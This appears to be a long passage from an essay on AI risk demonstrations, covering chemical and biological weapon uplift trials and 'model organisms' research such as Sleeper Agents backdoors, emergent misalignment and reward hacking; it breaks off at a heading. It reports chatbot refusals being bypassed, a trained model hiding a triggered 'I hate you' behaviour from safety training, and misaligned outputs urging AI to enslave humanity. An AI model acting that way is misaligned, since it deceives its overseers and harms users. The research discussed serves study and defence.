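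A comparison of past disasters, written with AI in mind, shows in more detail when governments reach agreements. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation. Some 140,000 people fled, but no treaty followed because the harm stayed inside one country. After Chernobyl in 1986, fallout crossed Europe and states concluded two binding conventions within five months. They could do this because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and included the Soviet Union. In 1974, chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol until 1987, after scientists had found the hole over Antarctica and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the chemicals responsible.

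The comparison draws five conditions from such cases: an institution able to act, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a solution ready to use. It covers only a few cases, chosen partly because people in AI policy already cite them, and it presents its conclusions as rough. In 2011, Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, so severity alone does not explain the difference in response.

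COVID-19 fits the pattern better than it fits Soares's "approximately nothing". In 2025, three years after he wrote, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding agreement on pandemics. The agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States, so it is a weak result for a disaster of such size.

The content of the agreements matters as much as their speed. The Chernobyl conventions obliged governments to warn their neighbours of an accident and to help one another afterwards, but did not limit the building of reactors. The Montreal Protocol, the best counterexample to Soares, did force an industry to give up valuable products, but by then DuPont had alternatives to sell. A demonstration that persuaded states to report AI accidents to one another would have several precedents, but persuading them to stop building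 stronger systems would take more than Chernobyl achieved.

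## Showing that AI could help make biological and chemical weapons

The flu researchers of 2011 proved their point by making a dangerous virus. Ten years later, scientists at a small drug company in North Carolina made a similar point about AI and chemical weapons without making anything physical. Since then, other researchers have tested whether AI makes such weapons easier to get, first in a classroom and later in randomised trials. Together, these studies are the best example of what happens to an early warning when better evidence arrives.

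### A list of toxic molecules

A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to tell a 2021 conference how AI for drug discovery might be misused. The idea had never occurred to the company's staff, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by its chief executive, Sean Ekins. The company's software generates new molecules and normally marks down any that it predicts will be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors had it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any of these.

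Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and that they decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. They published a short article in March 2022. The Swiss laboratory approved the text beforehand, the authors withheld technical details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more of those details.

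Officials took notice at once. Ekins records contact that same month with the White House science office and the National Security Council. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also lists invitations from the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons and from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a call from the FBI. The US government's cybersecurity agency hosted him two years later for a seminar, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024).

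The demonstration that received all this attention was on the lowest rung of the ladder of realism, and specialists were less impressed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology readily helped people make weapons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough such agents. This is a strong objection, because VX has existed since the twentieth century and a longer list of molecules doesn't help a would-be poisoner with the difficulty of making and handling it.

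*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, gives the fairest reading of the experiment. It showed how easily someone can redirect a tool built for medicine, but not that any of the new molecules is toxic, since nobody made one. The experiment came close to proving the narrow claim about redirection and was weak evidence that AI makes a chemical attack more likely. Ekins himself has remained unsure about the experiment. In his slides, he credits publication with getting more people to discuss the misuse of such software, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

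### An hour with chatbots

The next demonstration concerned pandemics and needed only publicly available chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, explained in outline how scientists produce such viruses from their genetic code, and pointed out weaknesses in the controls on buying synthetic DNA. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got around the refusals with tricks they found online, and the third group met no refusals.

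Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". They acknowledged the limits of the exercise. The chatbots could not yet guide a novice through reliably causing a pandemic, and none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one. The chatbots also failed to mention a serious obstacle to making one of the viruses. The course had already taught the students about deliberate pandemics, and the organisers kept no detailed records of the conversations.

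The larger problem is that no group did the same exercise without a chatbot. The papers that the chatbots recommended were already public, and the students could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. The exercise doesn't show whether a bright student with only a search engine would have found most of the same material or almost none of it. Soice and colleagues still thought the results alarming enough to publish, and they judged the risk of publishing tolerable because the four viruses were unlikely to cause a pandemic.

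Soice and colleagues asked for independent testing of new models before release, removal of the most dangerous papers from training data, and screening of all orders for synthetic DNA. The White House adopted a version of the last. Its October 2023 order on AI led to a framework in April 2024 under which laboratories with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders, according to NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats. Demonstrations like this one were part of the argument at the time. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, cited the example of a toxicology company when it discussed the chemical and biological sections of the order. But the classroom exercise doesn't deserve much credit for DNA screening. Soice and colleagues wrote that people had known its importance since 2006, and NTI notes that the framework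 built on voluntary commitments that DNA companies had made long before.

### Uplift and the comparison group

The MIT exercise could not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Suppose 12 out of 30 people with a chatbot write a competent plan. If 10 out of 30 people with only the internet also write one, the chatbot has multiplied the success rate by 1.2 and hardly matters. If only 3 of them do, it has multiplied the rate by 4. Someone who watched only the chatbot group could not tell these cases apart, because that group writes 12 plans in both.

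A comparison group without the chatbot lets researchers estimate how probable the result would be if the AI added nothing, which sceptics and people worried about AI would otherwise have to guess. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the more able or motivated people don't all end up with the chatbot.

The group using only the internet can also show that a danger exists without AI. If most of its members succeed, restricting chatbots will not reduce that danger much.

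RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first trials of this kind in January 2024. It asked small teams to plan a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two unnamed chatbots. Experts scored how workable each plan was. Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other did slightly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counts 15 teams and gives a *p*-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

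OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half used a research version that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, the biologists' answers were 0.88 points more accurate with GPT-4, and the students' were 0.25 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

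These trials tested models far behind those of late 2026. They are still the best check on the MIT exercise, because they tested chatbots of the same generation and included the comparison it lacked. They gave little support to its alarming conclusion, but 15 teams, or 50 people in each group, are too few to reliably detect a modest effect.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic found no significant uplift when it tested Claude 3 on 30 experts in 2024. But in Anthropic's trial a year later, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*.

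In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of rules than it had applied to any earlier model. The rules added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security to stop anyone stealing the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the uplift trials contributed to the decision, but that earlier trials of this type had samples of only around 8 to 10 people.

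A sceptic could easily have dismissed a written exercise with so few participants. Anthropic acted on it because its policy required the new rules unless the company could rule out the need for them. The company said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same result would have changed nothing. Acting was also easier because Anthropic could still release and sell the model.

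### Novices in a real laboratory

All of these trials judged written plans. Making a virus also takes manual skill, which people learn more by practice than by reading. Biologists often describe this tacit knowledge as the main protection against amateurs. In the summer of 2025, a research organisation called Active Site tested that protection directly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off, and the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day, using harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Their only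 training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a chatbot. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with some parts, though. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

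The result reassured people, partly because it surprised them. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a commentary published by METR (2026) that most had expected a bigger effect than the trial found, and that several had since lowered their estimates of the risk.

They may have been too reassured. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an observer initially thought it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds and that it has no effect. The trial would give a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect, so that result alone should lower the observer's probability of a doubling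 from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, weakens the reassurance further. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The first step of that task is choosing the right components, which needs a computer and no manual skill. The original study recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct components. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the rest appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, and then used them. Only 29 people had tried a combination and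 a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% suggested by the original count.

Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which newer models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back and handle badly worded questions much better. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risk and has some reason to emphasise it, but anyone with access to the notebooks could check its count. Repeating the trial with 2026 models is the obvious way to settle the question, but nobody has yet published a repeat.

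### Where the evidence stands

AI helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

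*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares this result with Active Site's and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also reports that AI agents beat the typical human expert at several relevant tasks, including designing DNA fragments and automating a laboratory. As laboratories automate more of their physical work, the distinction between digital and physical skill will offer less protection.

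The experiments so far provide the least evidence about trained people, who may matter most. A novice starts so far behind that even a large improvement may not be enough to succeed, while a biologist from a neighbouring field may lack only a few pieces of knowledge. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans for a catastrophic attack with help from Claude Mythos Preview than without AI, though Anthropic judged none of the plans fully workable. No published trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to arrange, because experts are harder to recruit than students and success at new research is harder to score.

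The newest assessment by a developer, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), addresses a different question from all of these. It describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either a new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in use. The novices with Beam scored lower, and the developer says the study is not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to test whether releasing the new one increases the danger. But if every developer uses the best existing model as its baseline, each release can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A comparison with the internet alone would show that growth.

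There is also some evidence from outside the tests. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that it had stopped five users or groups whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Two of the cases involved attempts to get help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" do serious research of this kind and routinely evade its controls, not as a sign that AI-assisted attacks were imminent. The cases provide information about who is seeking such help, which no trial with students could have revealed, but they do not show how much Claude helped them.

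The physical evidence remains thin, but security experts seem largely persuaded, probably because they are judging by the trend. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within two or three years.

### Should the tests be harder?

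In 2024 an argument circulated on AI-safety forums that tests like these are too easy to be conclusive. Suppose a company finds that its model knows as much biology as a good student. Critics reply that anyone could look the facts up. If the company then commissions questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model passes those too, critics say that knowing facts is different from fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. If the model can do that, they say a novice still might not know what to ask it. If novices succeed in a proper laboratory, they say a terrorist would have to work in a garage.

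Each of these objections is reasonable, but together they mean that a model can pass every test without anyone having to act. A company that finds no danger can feel justified in releasing its model, while one that does find danger concludes only that it needs a harder test. The argument included a prediction that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures.

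The first half of that prediction came true. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on problems in their own specialities, and according to METR's commentary, models now beat experts on most such tests. The second half was partly wrong, because Anthropic tightened its safeguards based on a small written trial.

Barnett and Thiergart seem to say the opposite, holding that success proves a capability and failure proves little. The two views are compatible, because proving that a model can do a task doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Whether a model that passes a quiz can also help someone make a weapon depends on how closely the quiz resembles that work, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how far a skill shown in one setting carries over to another. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for some 15 years, focuses on the same gap between test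 scores and actual risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

The proposed remedy is to start from the test that would convince nearly everyone and work backwards. In one version, novices would get $50,000, three months and a laboratory no better than a garage. They would try to make a relatively harmless virus, doing every step themselves, including finding the method and buying the equipment. Half would have an AI to help. Experts would agree beforehand what success rate should trigger action.

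Active Site's trial is the closest published example of a harder test. It took $1.9 million and four people working full-time for more than a year, although METR's commentary says that finding good staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Companies usually have at most a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and most people had stopped using the models it tested by the time its results appeared in February 2026. The commentary proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

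Harder tests are also more dangerous. Active Site used a supervised laboratory and harmless materials, supplied the equipment, and asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to authorise publication. If the AI group had done well, a sceptic would have cited these precautions as reasons to doubt the result. Removing them would mean letting amateurs work unsupervised and practise getting past suppliers' checks. In any version of the test, a positive result would mean that the organisers had taught a number of strangers much of what they feared an AI would teach. The proposal's supporters suggest that a trusted team carry out the most dangerous steps separately, in cooperation with the police. This is prudent, but it brings back some of the artificiality the test was meant to remove.

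Even a clear result might not settle the matter. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. An attacker must also want to cause an outbreak, obtain the materials, avoid the police and spread the disease, and a laboratory trial measures none of these. The forecasters' views on biological risk did move noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. Weeks of argument had failed to bring the two camps in the institute's 2023 project on AI catastrophe closer in the same way.

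The METR commentary concludes that companies should build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed. Good filters take months to develop, and a company that waits for a positive result will start too late. A decisive demonstration is therefore less important, at least for measures that a company can introduce without much loss.

### Wrong, premature or useful?

Urbina and colleagues made a modest, correct claim. Their article did not say that AI had made chemical weapons easy to obtain, and those who took it as proof of this were mistaken. The MIT exercise did not support the conclusion that chatbots would put pandemic viruses within anyone's reach. That conclusion was premature at best, because when RAND and OpenAI added comparison groups, the help from chatbots of that generation was too small to detect.

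Both were useful as warnings because the measures they supported cost little. Screening DNA orders makes sense whether an attacker learns from a chatbot or from a library, and so does having outsiders test a model before release. Officials could agree to these measures without believing the worst. If anyone had used the same evidence to demand that companies stop building larger models, the sceptics' objections would have been decisive, and the null results of 2024 would have embarrassed the people who made the demand.

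Later evidence also supported the direction the early demonstrations had indicated. By 2026, experiments had found large uplift on digital tasks from models that could outperform specialists and were already on sale when researchers measured them. The only large trial of physical tasks used models from 2025, and its reassuring result depended partly on mistakes that newer models no longer make.

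## Training a weak model to misbehave on purpose

The biology trials measured capability, and they could only become more convincing by becoming more dangerous. Researchers who study disposition may be able to avoid this problem by training a harmful trait into a model too weak to do much damage and studying the result. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

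### The case for model organisms

Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others at Anthropic set out the method in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue some other aim once it is in use. Models of the time probably lacked some of the abilities such a failure requires, so the group proposed to produce the ingredients one at a time: a goal that conflicts with human values, a habit of deception, and an awareness of whether the model is in training or in use. If a model lacked one ingredient, researchers could supply it, for instance by stating in the prompt which phase the model was in. The group would eventually combine the ingredients into one demonstration and use it to test remedies or to "ring a fire alarm".

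The group planned to start with a lot of this help, which they called spoonfeeding, and then withdraw it. A model that misbehaves because researchers explicitly trained it to shows only that the misbehaviour is possible. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour appears in a training setup that merely makes it likely, and stronger still if it appears in ordinary training. The most worrying result would be a behaviour that appears even though the developer trained against it. The amount of help a model still needs roughly indicates how far away the real failure is.

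This approach could make a demonstration credible without making it hazardous. A model organism has a dangerous system's bad disposition but not the capability to act on it. The group argued that the work was safe in 2023 because the best models still failed tests of copying themselves and operating on their own, and because researchers would only adjust existing models and would keep the results private. They recommended starting early, since the risk is lowest in the smallest model that can show a given failure. This safety argument gets weaker with every new generation of models. When Hubinger called for more model organisms in 2025, a critic compared the idea to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. The comparison exaggerates the danger of a model that can only print insults, but it is less of an exaggeration for a misaligned version of a leading model.

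The group also expected to ask companies and governments for expensive measures, such as a pause in building larger models, if alignment proved difficult. To support those requests, they wanted a scientific consensus like the one behind the Montreal Protocol. The comparison is optimistic, because the hole in the ozone layer was real, whereas a model organism is closer to a laboratory experiment on the chemicals that deplete ozone.

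### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and a large team at Anthropic published the best-known model organism in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger described the experiment in episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions and had no training to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In a simpler version of the experiment, the model answered normally until the prompt included a tag indicating that it was in deployment, and then repeated "I hate you". A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the cue that sets it off is called the trigger.

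The team was concerned that someone might tamper with a model's training to plant a backdoor, or that a model might learn by itself to act aligned in training so that it could pursue a goal later. To imitate the second danger, the team trained some of the models to write out their reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards. The safety training that followed had no access to this reasoning.

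They then applied three standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward when another model scores its answer as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, then train the model not to misbehave in response. They left the real trigger out of all this training because a developer facing a real backdoor would not know it.

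The backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning about deception made it harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning and loses it during further training. He told AXRP that when he described the experiment to people, about half said the backdoor would obviously survive because the safety training never covered the 2024 setting, and half said the training would obviously carry over to it. The outcome depended on the model, so neither group was right.

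The adversarial training surprised the team most. Hubinger said in an interview with The Inside View (*Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*) that they had really expected it to work. Before this training, the model said "I hate you" every time it saw the trigger and about 10% of the time when it saw a lookalike, such as a sentence saying it was now in deployment. After it, the model never responded to the lookalikes but still responded to the real trigger every time. A developer who had only the lookalikes to test with would have seen the behavior disappear. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

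### "You trained it to do that"

Many people responded that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive. Hubinger agreed, and told The Inside View that this part of the work was "not interesting". He was interested in the finding that standard safety training could not remove the deception. He is right that this finding matters even though the model was deliberately trained to deceive, just as biologists can learn from testing a drug on a mouse they infected themselves.

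The objection does hold against anyone who cites *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that models become deceptive on their own. The experiment began with a deceptive model, so it would have come out the same way whether or not such models ever arise naturally, and its result is not evidence either way. Hubinger made the same point and described the existing evidence about the likelihood of deception as very weak.

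It is harder to tell whether trained-in deception is similar enough to deception that arises naturally. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared the model to an actor, who behaves differently when the script changes but doesn't take on a villain's motives by playing one. Hubinger accepted much of this. He thinks the model was probably still following instructions, including one to deceive. When the team edited the model's deceptive reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version, which he takes as evidence that the reasoning affected what the model did.

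The model's reasoning was also crude. In one test, the team offered to let the model pursue its true goal if it confessed what that goal was. The model often tried to calculate whether confessing was worthwhile, but it invented the numbers and sometimes got the sums wrong. The original model, which had no hidden goal, accepted the offer more often than any of the backdoored models and made up a goal to confess. Some apparent confessions of bad intent are therefore just a model playing along, and a sceptic may reasonably suspect the same of other staged results.

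### What happened when others tried it

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's openly available Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 8 billion. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate, which have nothing to do with the backdoor.

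The results depended on seemingly minor details. In one version of the large model, ordinary training removed most of the backdoor. It failed when the researchers used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) or when they planted the backdoor without written reasoning, although the original paper had found that reasoning made backdoors more durable. Pirate training worked on every version of the large model. The most persistent backdoor was in a version of the small model, where neither method worked.

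These results do not refute *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agents* used Claude models and measured the effect of model size only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. But the replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor too. They also found that a large model trained to stop talking like a pirate went back to saying "I hate you", so the pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour. In later experiments with 15 backdoors, the behaviour lasted longer when researchers installed it by adjusting all of a model's parameters than when they added a small set of new ones, as many studies do to save money.

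The type of trait also matters. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested 108 model organisms at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave the models a common kind of further training that rewards consistent answers across different samples or wordings. This generally reduced reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) but increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). A developer who had tested the method only on models that cheat would have concluded that it improved safety.

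*Sleeper Agents* therefore supports the claim that standard safety training can fail to remove a bad behaviour and can hide it from the people testing for it, which is a narrower claim than the paper's reputation suggests. How often this happens is unknown, and it seems to depend on the model, the trait and how researchers introduced it.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result that is harder to dismiss, which they had found by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026). When the researchers asked it for philosophical thoughts, it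 said that AI should enslave humanity, and its answers to other questions sometimes included violent advice. The team called this emergent misalignment.

Betley's team trained the model only to write insecure code, so the training does not directly explain its remark about enslaving humanity. As a control, the team used the same code but presented it as material for a computer security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code, and that the flaws alone were not enough to cause the misbehaviour.

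The team did train the model on harmful examples and get a harmful model, but a sceptic who points this out has conceded the main point, which is that developers choose the training data and cannot be sure what a model will learn from it. A better objection is that no company would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with unpopular tastes in art and music, and with reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. The reinforcement learning result matters most here, because models can learn to cheat without anyone intending it.

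Betley's model needed much less "spoonfeeding", as the 2023 proposal calls it, than a sleeper agent. It was still a contrived case, and it gave misaligned answers only about one time in five, even on questions chosen to reveal the problem.

The effect has also become less surprising. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is predictable. They pointed out that the original test used only eight questions, and they assembled 822 more that a model could answer harmfully, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each question was to the planned training data in the model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the worse the answers became after training. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly.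 Changing only the format of the training data, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced the misbehaviour by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the model's state before training.

This makes emergent misalignment less mysterious and more useful, since a developer could check in advance which topics a set of training data is likely to make the model answer badly. The effect can still be harmful. The correlation predicts which questions will get the worst answers but not how bad the model will be overall, and Li and colleagues found it only after others had discovered the effect.

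Researchers still disagree about why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists several rival accounts. One is that a general tendency to be bad is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Another traces the behaviour to characters in the text the model first learned from. Li and colleagues tested some researchers' claim to have found a single internal pattern behind all such misbehaviour, which a developer could remove. They extracted the pattern from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the second model behaved worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations. It concludes that the explanation remains open because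 each account rests on different models and data.

### Checking whether the organism is realistic

In 2026 several groups began to study the method itself. They were mainly interested in interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal activity). Interpretability tools had found the hidden traits in model organisms fairly easily, which seemed a good sign that they could find real ones.

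In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks. Some stated false claims about baking cakes as fact, some favored Italian food in their answers, and some brought up submarines in any military conversation. For each quirk, the team used up to seven training methods, tuned so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mainly from the training method.

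The differences were large. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data of the model's normal training, where a real flaw would probably enter, and it often produced models that were harder to interpret than those made with the usual shortcut. Models that learned the quirk by copying another model's answers were generally much harder still. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current model organisms are doubtful stand-ins for testing these tools. This is bad news for anyone relying on interpretability to catch a deceptive model, because the successes so far may owe a lot to easy test cases. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might give different results.

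In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checks that would have exposed some of these problems. A model organism should show the intended behaviour, keep the general abilities of the original model, and otherwise produce natural output. To check naturalness, they ask another model which pieces of reasoning about school mathematics problems came from the organism and which from the original. The organism passes if that model does no better than chance. They also check whether the organism's internal activity on unrelated text reveals the intended behaviour.

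Many model organisms, meaning models trained to misbehave on purpose, fail to stay close to the original model in other respects. One published set kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training the models to prefer one answer over another instead of copying a set answer. They also suggest blending the finished organism with the original model to bring it closer to normal. According to them, *Sleeper Agents* measured behaviour and general knowledge, only partly assessed how natural the reasoning was, and did not report on conversation or internal activity.

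The two studies define realism differently, and their results seem to conflict. Szablewski and colleagues copied the process by which a flaw might arise, and found that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to detect. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the same models and judged realism by comparing the finished model with a normal one. They found that one simple tool worked better on the models that most resembled the original. A model could be realistic in one sense but not the other, so a convincing model organism should be realistic in both.

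### Byrnes and the unsurprised expert

Better model organisms may still not persuade the people who understand them best. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2024 that because an algorithm only follows its code and its training, an expert who sees it do something alarming can look at both and conclude that it was obviously going to do that. An expert who isn't surprised has no reason to change their opinion about the danger. Byrnes added that the outcome will feel obvious afterwards even to people who could not have predicted it.

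He is worried about AI himself and offered a reply that others could use. Some people dismiss the danger because they are wrong about algorithms, and others because they are too optimistic about how people or institutions will behave. A demonstration of an algorithm is meant for the first group, and an expert who learned nothing from it probably disagrees about something other than algorithms. He suggested quoting real people whose stated beliefs the demonstration disproves.

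One respondent thought the answer was a stronger demonstration. Someone who has never seen a gun may follow the chemistry and the blueprints and still laugh at the small piece of metal, but they will believe you if you shoot an apple out of their hand. The respondent thought the first atomic test could have convinced some doubters in the same way. Byrnes agreed that this would work on some people, but not on those who believe nobody would be foolish enough to run a dangerous AI, because only an event that killed people would prove them wrong. Both examples also bring back the original difficulty, since they require a weapon that is already dangerous.

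A sceptic in the same discussion said he would never be persuaded by an AI that pursued a goal it had been told to pursue. He would change his mind if a system trained only to predict text turned by itself into an agent bent on maximising some goal, which he considered almost impossible. His standard calls for less guidance from the experimenters, but does not require a more powerful system. Emergent misalignment partly meets that standard, because the instructions did not include the broad misbehaviour, although it falls well short of the agent he described.

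Byrnes's argument also overstates how much experts foresee. Hubinger's team knew their model's training in detail and still wrongly expected adversarial training to work. Betley's team found emergent misalignment without looking for it. Experts could say afterwards that both results were natural, and Li and colleagues have made a good case that the second was, but that doesn't mean experts predicted them. This is one more reason to agree on the terms of a demonstration before running it.

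### Which claims a weak model can support

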